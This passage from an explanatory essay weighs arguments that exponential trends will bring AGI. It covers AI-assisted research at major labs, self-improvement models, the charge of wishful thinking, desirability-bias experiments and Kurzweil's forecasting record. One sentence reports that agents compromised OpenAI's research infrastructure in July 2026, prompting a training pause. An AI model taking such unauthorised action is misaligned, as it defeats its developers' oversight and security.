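The loss is about a third if algorithms keep improving as before. Algorithms might improve more slowly, because researchers would have less new computing power for experiments. The last column shows that case, in which the loss is nearly 60%. If METR's time horizon slowed in proportion, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.3 months in the first case and almost nine months in the second. Forecasters who extend today's trend into the 2030s are therefore assuming that spending will take an ever larger share of the economy, or that something else will make up for slower growth in spending.

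### AI systems that do AI research

AI itself is the most likely replacement. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, research effort can grow much faster than companies can hire people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000.

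These figures measure how much the agents work, which may differ greatly from how much they achieve. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, partly because of limits on computing power.

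OpenAI's November report, which gave the 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, also found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says the median researcher was by then using $2,400 of AI a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had bills of up to $23,000 a day.

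If AI agents are better at some tasks than others, the tasks they do poorly limit the overall gain, just as the sequential part of a program limits the gain from extra processors. One example, from a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, is a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If agents make coding instantaneous and leave everything else unchanged, the team works only twice as fast.

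In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

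The next month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. In an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. That requires much less than speeding up research from end to end, so both statements could be true. A company also has reasons to report low risk in a safety assessment and fast progress in an interview. The October finding deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer measurements, because it rests on measurements itself.

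The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not otherwise pay it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

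Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

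The result surprised some specialists. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump, which Mowshowitz says was a possible reading of Anthropic's public models alone.

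If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
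2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must do four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated a 12-fold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's figure. But this agreement is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them and Cotra's estimate depends on simple assumptions. The exact number matters less than the third step, which is that AI's help has to keep increasing just for progress to stay at twice its old rate.

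### When would self-improvement accelerate?

Chollet thought such help would run out. In his 2012 model, a self-improving AI may progress exponentially at first, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, and the rate of progress eventually falls towards zero. Exponentially growing computing power would allow the AI to progress linearly. His conclusion follows largely from his assumption that the total value of all discoveries is finite. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a 2017 essay in which Chollet added that self-improving systems such as civilisation run into bottlenecks and "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice".

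MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, frames the dispute as a question of how an AI system's power scales with resources and further improvement. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that AI does all the research on algorithms and that doubling the algorithms' efficiency doubles the amount of research done each month. Let k be the amount of work that each doubling requires, as a multiple of the work for the previous one. If the first doubling takes T months, then

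time for the nth doubling = T × (k/2)^(n−1)

The table starts with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Value of k | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 41 | 61 |

Progress accelerates when k is below 2, continues at a steady exponential pace when k equals 2, and slows when k is above 2. In the first row, any number of doublings would take no more than 48 months in total. That is impossible in practice, so some other limit would have to apply.

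The threshold drops if research also needs computing power for experiments. If work and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the work multiplies research output by only √2, or about 1.41. Progress then accelerates only if k is below 1.41. With k = 1.5, each doubling would take 6% longer than the last, whereas it would take 25% less time if research depended on work alone.

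With k = 2, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the last, which takes twice the work and twice the computing power. If the number of chips keeps growing, the efficiency of algorithms would eventually double at the same pace as computing power. Even fully automated research could therefore depend on growth in chips, electricity and spending.

The evidence on k is too poor to show which case applies. On the ImageNet test that Davidson studied, better algorithms cut the computing power needed 44-fold while total researcher-years doubled. If researchers' time was the only input, k was about 1.13, well below either threshold. But if the computing power for their experiments grew a thousandfold over the same seven years and mattered as much as their time, the research input grew about 45-fold and k was about 2. The same record can therefore support a forecast of runaway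 progress or one of steady growth, depending on how much the experiments contributed.

### Limits in sight and ways round them

People who expect a slowdown within a few years can point to limits that are already close. The largest companies' capital spending has caught up with their cash flow and cannot double many more times, and growth in new chip capacity has already slowed. AI can offset this only by contributing more and more to research, and the tasks it does worst will increasingly limit the speed of progress. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion compares such tasks to the neck of a bottle, which limits how fast liquid can flow out.

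Safety problems can also limit progress. After OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and some restrictions lasted longer.

These limits are a strong reason to expect growth to slow, but they are much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do. If the present pace continued for four more years, computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined would double almost 12 times, an increase of about 3,000-fold. Someone who accepts all these limits could still expect AGI before they take effect, or some years afterwards at a slower pace.

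People who expect progress to continue reply that obstacles are visible before anyone has invented ways round them. For example, training models to reason provided one way round the shortage of text. Companies also adapt quickly. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but teams moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the fall. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. OpenAI's pretraining losses have also fallen faster in 2026, which suggests that researchers are still finding large improvements.

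People could use that reply to defend any forecast, including one made in 1976 that aircraft speeds would keep rising, so it needs a reason to expect a solution in this case. The best reason is that demand for AI is still growing fast, whereas growth in iPod storage and aircraft speeds ended when too few people would pay for more. Companies with rapidly growing revenue can fund many attempts to get round each obstacle, and AI agents make the attempts cheaper. But a solution can arrive late, and a delay of a few years in one input would break the trend. A limit on money also differs from a shortage of text or electricity, because once AI takes as large a share of world output as people will give it, its developers can only get more from each dollar.

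## Is the appeal to exponential growth wishful thinking?

Many people who expect exponential growth to bring AGI would also like AGI to arrive, so critics accuse them of wishful thinking. The critics are often right about these hopes, but the hopes are little evidence against the argument, and sceptics have wishes too. Experiments show that wishes affect forecasts, though much less when people give probabilities than when they simply predict what will happen.

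### The critics' charge

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted a special issue to the singularity, the predicted explosion in machine intelligence. Its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, mentions the idea's "loopy glory" but explains that most of the contributors had not publicly taken a side. The harshest article was *Singular Simplicity*, in which Nordmann (2008), a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, wrote that the argument was "shot through with sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking, and irresponsibility".

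Nordmann doubts that technology as a whole has sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. He thinks the inventions since his own birth in 1956 have mattered much less. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that all progress is accelerating, but it doesn't affect the narrower argument about AI, which depends only on the growth in computing power that Nordmann accepts. One of the magazine's readers made this point, commenting that the real question was whether people could get enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI.

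Nordmann's better objection is that enthusiasts apply a trend from one field to another. Moore's law lasted partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep up. Enthusiasts then assumed similar growth in biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind. For example, in 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and in 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took great concentration, and that removing this obstacle would require knowing much more about how thoughts relate to events in the brain.

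In this example, 20-fold growth every four years would have brought the links to 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, more than 200 times the speed of speech. Linear growth would have given 173 bits a minute, or about 22 letters. In 2021 researchers reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his brain could write 90 letters a minute, and in 2023 two teams reported speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was right about 2020, but progress was much faster than linear.

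The science journalist John Horgan compared the singularity to religion in the same issue. His essay, *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), reports that brain specialists found the enthusiasts' claims naive, because each brain is unique and far more complex than the enthusiasts assumed. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* quotes his conclusion that belief in the singularity is religious rather than scientific, "a kind of rapture for nerds". His main argument was that nobody knows how the brain encodes thoughts, so nobody could copy a mind into a machine. This is a strong objection to the hope of living on as software but a weak one to AGI, because developers have since built capable AI systems without knowing how the brain encodes thoughts.

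In 2017 Rodney Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review that some claims about AGI rest on "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument". He was referring to what people told him when he questioned whether they should fear AGI, which was that he did not understand how powerful it would be. Since nobody knows how to build AGI, its supporters can credit it with any power they like, and no evidence can refute them. Brooks treats careless extrapolation of exponentials as a separate mistake. His remark about faith therefore doesn't apply to a forecast such as "AI's time horizon will double every seven months", which can be tested and which later measurements contradicted.

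### How believers answered in 2008

Believers already knew these objections. In January 2008, five months before the special issue, Thomas McCabe posted a list of them, with replies, to SL4, an e-mail list for people interested in the singularity. The table gives the shorter exchanges from *Singularity Objections* (McCabe, 2008).

| Objection | McCabe's reply | How good the reply was |
|---|---|---|
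| AI exists only in science fiction | So did Moon rockets, until 1969 | Shows that fiction sometimes comes true, but not that AI will |
| People always predict big changes within their own lifetimes | The goal is worthwhile even if it takes thousands of years | Changes the subject from when it will happen to whether it is desirable |
| The singularity is the Rapture in different clothes | Ordinary people would bring it about under the ordinary laws of physics | Right about the mechanism, but doesn't explain why people believe in it |
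| Moore's law is slowing down | It has continued into 2008, and engineers expect at least another decade | Mostly right, although the doubling time lengthened |
| Progress on simpler AI has been slow | People stop calling AI "AI" once it works, and nobody has surveyed it all | Plausible, but McCabe had no data |
| A war or a shortage of resources could cause a long delay | Even the Second World War did not slow technology | One case, and not a shortage of the things AI needs |

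McCabe's longest answer was to the objection that extending a graph proves nothing. He agreed that such a projection doesn't make AI certain, but listed several ways more computing power could produce it. Researchers might scan a brain and simulate it, and one team had already simulated a second of activity in a network as complex as half a mouse brain. Molecular nanotechnology might supply enormous computing power and a full map of the brain. Or programmers might simulate evolution until it produced a mind, without needing to understand how that mind worked. McCabe concluded that these possibilities were "certainly heavy enough to make the issue worth our attention".

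This is the weak form of the argument from exponential growth. Its conclusion has held up well, but its reasons have held up less well, since today's leading models came from none of those routes. Still, all of the routes depended on computing power, as did the one that worked, which counts against a sceptic's claim that McCabe was right by luck. McCabe also saw that people might build a mind without understanding it, a possibility that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves denied three years later.

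McCabe's reply to the objection that Kurzweil's graphs were unrealistic was weaker. He said that the case for AI did not depend on Kurzweil's predictions, and referred readers to his answer about graphs. But that answer also relied on computing power continuing to grow, so anyone who doubted Kurzweil's graphs had reason to doubt it too.

### Wanting a conclusion, and being wrong about it

Critics who call an argument wishful thinking may be making any of three accusations:

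1. The believer wants the conclusion to be true.
2. This wish caused the belief.
3. The argument is unsound.

Each accusation needs its own evidence. We can learn what people want by asking them or looking at what they stand to gain. To show that a wish caused a belief, we need to know what the person would have believed without the wish. To show that an argument is unsound, we have to find a false premise or a faulty step.

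Suppose a shareholder in a solar panel company predicted in 2010 that panels would become much cheaper. The shareholder wanted this because cheaper panels would sell better, and may have believed it only for that reason. The prediction was still correct, and so was the argument for it from past prices, which anyone without shares could have checked.

Nordmann switches between these accusations without saying so. After his examples of brain links and blood tests, he writes that both cases of "mindless extrapolation constitute wishful thinking". He gives good reasons to think the extrapolations ignored real obstacles, but no evidence that anyone made them because of a wish. People can also extrapolate mindlessly towards things they dread, as many did with population growth. His best objections don't depend on the accusation of wishful thinking.

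A person's motives matter when we have to take their word. Suppose a listener thinks a trend has a 30% chance of reaching its goal and can't examine the data, but can ask an expert. The table shows how much the answer should change the listener's estimate, depending on how readily the expert says yes.

| Expert | Says yes if the trend will reach the goal | Says yes if it won't | Listener's belief after a yes | Listener's belief after a no |
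|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Gains if people believe it | 98% | 80% | 34% | 4% |
| Would say yes whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 30% | (never says no) |

When an expert has a strong motive to say yes, the yes is very weak evidence for the trend, but it isn't evidence against it. If the expert would say yes whatever the facts, a listener who started at 30% should stay there, and dropping to 10% because the speaker is biased is a mistake. The table also shows why a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than the same statement from a neutral observer, as when the head of an AI company says that progress is about to stall.

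Motive also matters when the speaker has chosen which data to show. Suppose an enthusiast follows 20 measures of technology, and each has a 10% chance of looking exponential for a few years by luck. The chance that at least one will is 88%. An audience that sees only that chart will be impressed, even though the enthusiast would probably have found one like it if nothing were growing exponentially. The audience can guard against this by asking what else the speaker could have shown.

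Critics choose their data too. Nordmann's essay came with an illustrated timeline of inventions, meant to show that his grandmother's generation had seen more change than his. One reader complained that the timeline's message depended on which inventions it included, and joked that the light bulb was very large and the personal computer very small. Another reader initially agreed with Nordmann but switched sides after making a long list of changes since about 1957, from pacemakers and container shipping to satellite navigation.

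By this standard, it makes little sense to dismiss METR's chart of time horizons because of who likes it. Outsiders have reanalysed the data and argued about the results in detail. It is more reasonable to be suspicious of the faster progress reported at Anthropic, because the company profits if people believe in it. Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence, so they have to rely largely on METR's independence.

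### What experiments show about wishes and forecasts

Psychologists call the measurable form of wishful thinking desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. People often expect what they hope for, but this doesn't show that their hopes caused their expectations. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Voters may have liked a candidate and expected him to win for the same reason, such as a good speech, or may have switched to the candidate they thought would win. Similarly, AI researchers may be hopeful about AI because people who expect it to succeed are more likely to choose that career.

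Researchers have to assign wishes at random to isolate their effect. In a 1951 experiment, children drew cards from packs after learning how many of the cards had pictures. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was much smaller in a 1953 experiment with adult students. Across all the packs, 61% predicted the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

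Krizan and Windschitl (2007) combined the experiments of this kind in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, but left out the children's results as an outlier.

| Question | Number of people | Effect of wanting the outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? (games of chance) | 841 | odds of a yes multiplied by 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| How likely is it? (games of chance) | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations | −0.10 to 0.12 |
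| How likely is it? (contests, share prices and similar events) | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations | 0.08 to 0.31 |

If wanting an outcome multiplies the odds that people predict it by 2.26, the share who predict it would rise from 40% to 60%. Wanting an outcome has practically no effect on the probabilities people estimate in games of chance, and a small effect for more natural events. If people's estimates for those events typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, wanting the outcome adds about four points.

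One of the natural events in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) was the Dow Jones share index moving by more than 20 points in a week. People estimated how likely this was. Some would win a prize if it happened and others if it didn't, but both groups gave similar probabilities. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that wishes can influence which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge a given body of evidence. AGI forecasters don't have a complete set of facts to judge, so wishes can still affect their forecasts. An enthusiast who spends years reading about AI breakthroughs may judge that evidence fairly and still end up too confident.

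Wishes affect yes-or-no predictions much more than probability estimates. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) suggests that this is because people who have to guess tend to guess in the direction they hope for. The bias nearly disappeared in trivia questions, except when the two possible answers seemed equally plausible.

A later series of experiments found the same difference in real contests. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students a video of a college basketball game and promised each a candy bar if a randomly assigned team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left and one point between the teams. When asked which team would win, 75.4% of students chose their own, compared with 48.9% when asked which team was more likely to win. Logically the two questions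 should get the same answer, but people seem more willing to follow a hunch when asked for a prediction. A preregistered experiment with an endurance race gave similar results. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2022) also found the bias in predictions about events that did not depend on chance alone.

Professionals may do the same. Park and colleagues mention oil experts who predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. Statements such as "AGI will arrive by 2030" or "AGI will not happen this century" are also yes-or-no predictions. On this evidence, we should trust them less than a probability from the same person.

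The largest recent experiments suggest that fear produces more wishful thinking than hope does. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify patterns on a screen. One type of pattern carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, so they had no financial reason to deceive themselves. Across four experiments, 1,114 people identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns correctly but 69.8% of the threatening ones. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the effect appeared again for losses but not for gains, about which participants were slightly pessimistic.

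Ambiguity made the bias worse. In the experiment with electric shocks, the bias was about 2.5 percentage points for patterns that were easy or moderately hard to identify and 8 points for the hardest. Multiplying the bonus for accuracy, in some cases by 200, didn't reduce the bias unless people could use extra effort to get a better look at the evidence.

None of these experiments was about AI, and participants would learn the outcomes within minutes or weeks. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) argue that people restrain their hopes when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. People forecasting AGI in 20 years have little reason for that restraint, and the evidence is far more ambiguous than with a deck of cards, so the bias could be larger. Experience may not remove it, since Massey (2011) suggests that experience can help people distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones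 while also giving them material to justify the predictions they prefer.

The experiments therefore can't show how much of anyone's confidence in AGI comes from wishful thinking. They are evidence against the idea that wishing routinely leads people to see a slim chance as a near certainty. Critics should also be wary of how natural the accusation feels, because people generally believe that others are too optimistic about the future.

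### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetimes?

A more specific version of the charge is that people expect wonderful technologies to arrive just in time for themselves. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed the pattern. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Under Kelly's law, most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology will fall before that point, though he presented this as a hypothesis based on hunches.

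Predictions can fit this law without wishful thinking. If everyone lived to 80 and expected AGI in 20 years, regardless of age, every prediction by someone under 60 would fall within that person's lifetime. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that AI predictions most often fell 15 to 25 years ahead, so most young or middle-aged predictors would have fit the law automatically.

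Age provides a better test. If people chose dates so that they would live to see them, a 30-year-old could predict a wait of 50 years but a 70-year-old only ten, so older people should predict much shorter waits. Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 95 predictions. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the database, credits Sotala with the more rigorous work on the law. For 65 of the predictions, Sotala could compare the predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 80, or knew that the predictor would be dead by then.

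AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and predicted waiting time as −0.017. Older people expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, or that some other effect hides it.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had invalidated that paper's comparison of experts with non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. But the correlation with age doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. A more important limitation is that the database includes people who feared AI or didn't care about living to see it, while Kelly's law is about favourable predictions. A few people who hope AI will save their lives could fit the law without affecting the average much.

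Kurzweil is the obvious candidate for wishful thinking. He was born in 1948 and predicts the singularity for 2045, when he will turn 97, so with an ordinary life expectancy he would die before it arrives. But Horgan's essay reports that Kurzweil had adopted an anti-ageing regimen to live long enough to benefit. The regimen shows how much he wants the singularity and that he takes his own forecast seriously.

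Forecasts of 15 to 25 years may be popular for a less personal reason. A breakthrough predicted for then is soon enough to attract money and attention, but far enough away that the forecaster will rarely have to answer for a mistake. That incentive is the same at every age, so the test would not detect it.

### Motives on every side

People who raise money have the clearest interest in showing an exponential chart. Brooks says he showed sponsors the growth in iPod storage when he was helping to fund more than 90 research groups at MIT. Nordmann describes a subtler case, in which specialists from different fields must trust one another's claims and "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". Today's AI companies need far larger sums, and their investors want to hear that growth will continue.

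A founder's wish can also make a forecast more accurate, because founders can act on it. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so has a better chance of winning. For this reason, Krizan and Windschitl's review excluded outcomes that people could influence. The chip industry's plan to keep up with Moore's law similarly helped the law hold. If AI companies believe that more computing power will bring AGI, they will buy more of it, which will help sustain the trend. But their belief can't change how much computing power AGI needs, or what physics allows.

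How founders use their own money is better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell investors. For example, Amodei's caution in ordering computing power fits his statement that he is less sure of Anthropic's revenue than of the technology.

The hope for a longer life is a powerful motive for accepting the argument, but two of its best-known critics, Horgan and Brooks, rejected it even though they wanted its conclusion to be true. Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008) reproduces the opening of the essay Horgan wrote at 54, in which he lists his grey hair, bad knee and worse memory and says he "would love to believe" that the singularity is near. Brooks wrote in 2017 that he would like AGI to exist, and that this had always been his reason for working in robotics and AI.

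Other people accept the argument and dread the conclusion. Nordmann himself noticed that the singularity was popular "among enthusiasts and doomsayers alike", which counts against the charge of wishful thinking, because few people wish for a machine that might kill them. One theory would explain both groups. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that strong feelings about an outcome, whether hope or fear, make it seem more likely, because people mistake their excitement for a sign that it will happen. But other researchers failed to replicate this in 2016, and their combined analysis favoured the hypothesis that there is no effect.

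People who warn about AGI have incentives to exaggerate in public. A danger attracts more attention and funding if it seems close, and someone who thinks a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed warning may deliberately err on the side of alarm. But exaggerating isn't the same as wishful thinking, which is believing something because one wants it to be true.

If Engelmann and colleagues' results carry over to AI, fear of AGI should make people more inclined to doubt that it is coming. Someone who expects AGI to take away their career, or worse, would feel better believing that the trend will soon flatten, and that belief would be easier to hold the more ambiguous the evidence is. This is only a conjecture, because an electric shock a few seconds away is very different from a technology that may be years away. But it is at least as well supported as the claim that enthusiasts believe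 in AGI because they hope for it.

Sceptics can also have reputations to protect. An expert who has spent decades explaining why AI will disappoint would lose face by changing sides, just as an enthusiast would. Brooks deals with this by attaching dates to his forecasts. *Predictions Scorecard* grades the predictions he published on 1 January 2018, and even his category "Not In My Lifetime" has a date, after 2049. He has a reason to grade himself generously, but the fixed dates let anyone check his grades.

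Brooks's own case shows that motives are a poor guide to who is right. In 2017 he wanted AGI, had used an exponential chart to raise money, and had spent his career in the field that would benefit most. Anyone judging by those motives would have expected him to be too optimistic, but he wrote that AGI research seemed mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as 50 years earlier, and called the success of deep learning "an isolated event".

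## How can a particular exponential argument be checked?

Motives are a poor guide to who is right, so readers have to judge the argument itself. Most readers can't redo the research behind a forecast, but they can check whether the forecaster has supplied what an exponential argument needs. The table lists seven checks, with examples of passing and failing each.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
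| The growing quantity has a name and a measurement | "The price of solar panels per watt" | "Technology" |
| The speaker shows the whole series, misses included | A chart of every AI model tested since 2019, along with the forecasts that went wrong | A list of successes |
| The speaker argues that the quantity bears on the problem | Deep Blue's designers estimated how many rating points a faster computer would gain | A line for computing power crosses a line marked "human brain", without further explanation |
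| The speaker states the cause of the growth and its nearest limit | "Spending drives about a third of the growth and can double about three more times" | "It has kept going for decades" |
| The speaker gives the distance left in doublings, as a range | "Ten to 20 doublings, at one or two years each, so 10 to 40 years" | "We're nearly there" |
| The forecast has a date and could fail | "AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's tests by June 2026" | "AI will soon change everything" |
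| The speaker accepts the same method where its result is unwelcome | A nuclear engineer who extends the falling price of computer chips also extends the rising cost of nuclear power | A believer treats every rise as the trend and every dip as an accident |

An argument that fails a check supports its conclusion less than it seems to, but the conclusion may still be true. How much the failure matters depends on the claim. A forecast of one doubling doesn't need to explain what causes the growth, because the trend has little time to break, but a forecast of thirty doublings does. Someone who claims only that a problem deserves attention doesn't need to name a year, but should still say what evidence would change their mind.

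The same checks apply to sceptics. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used one set of tools to judge both Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI.

### Kurzweil's computers and his scorecards

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says he began studying rates of change because technology businesses often fail by releasing an invention at the wrong time. The dates of his forecasts therefore matter by his own standard.

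In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 in 2019 dollars) would match the human brain, at 20 million billion calculations a second. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion calculations a second, about 1,800 times too few. The iMac is a harsh test, because a graphics card that sold for about $1,200 that year could do roughly 100 trillion simple, low-precision operations a second. A computer with four of these cards fell short by a factor of only about 50.

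The programmer Dan Luu, who graded many of Kurzweil's forecasts, marks this one "undefined" instead of false. In *Futurist predictions*, he objects that a count of calculations means little unless one says which kind. Kurzweil named his quantity but didn't define it well enough for anyone to measure it in 2019.

A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, and a factor of 1,800 is nearly eleven. The forecast was about 6 to 11 years too early at Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year, and 11 to 22 years too early at one doubling every two years. Kurzweil defended the forecast by arguing that even large errors would move the date by only a few years, but he assumed that the pace would hold.

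Kurzweil did give a cause for the growth, which was that a new technology replaces each one that reaches its limits. But he relied on the shape of the curve and missed a limit that, as Luu points out, chip engineers already knew about. This limit was much nearer than the smallest possible transistor. For decades, smaller transistors had also let chips run faster without overheating. Undergraduate courses at the time taught that this benefit was about to end, after which adding transistors would no longer bring the usual gains in speed.

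Kurzweil was also selective about which curves he drew. He charted computing power in detail but did not chart human life expectancy, though he wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to it and would add more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. A chart of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown roughly a straight line that was starting to flatten.

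Several people have graded Kurzweil's forecasts, with very different results. Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009, and later its forecasts for 2019.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, made since the 1990s | 86% right, counting 12 that were off by a year or two |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | At most about half right; the harshest group judged 30% true and 57% false |
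| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | About 24% of votes for "true" or "weakly true", 65% for "false" or "weakly false" |
| Luu | 59, from a list on Wikipedia | 7% right |

The graders used different lists and different standards. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told the volunteers to judge only whether a prediction was accurate and to ignore how trivial it was. Luu counts a prediction as wrong if any part of it fails. Kurzweil said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu gives him no credit because only the part about book-sized computers came true.

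Luu also objects to adding up the volunteers' votes, because the volunteers could skip any prediction. When the votes are averaged for each prediction separately, only three of the 105 come out as "true". But a reply to Luu, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, disputes how he judges track records, and no single percentage can show how good a forecaster Kurzweil is.

Still, no outside grading comes close to the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports the results of his predictions for 2009, Armstrong calls him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. A forecaster who counts most of his misses as hits can't learn from them, and Luu complains that Kurzweil kept using the same method after it had failed.

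It also matters which predictions came true, because some successes do almost nothing to support a theory of exponential progress. Armstrong's volunteers gave their best scores for 2019 to the predictions that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue. They agreed unanimously that several predictions about virtual reality were false. Luu gives the example of cochlear implants. Kurzweil correctly expected them to be widely used, but their use had grown slowly and linearly.

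Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still open. It has a clear test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, for charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges try to tell a machine from people by conversation alone. The rules require two-hour interviews, so a brief exchange with a chatbot won't decide the bet. Kurzweil may well win, though in a different way than he expected.

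### Stine's infinite speed

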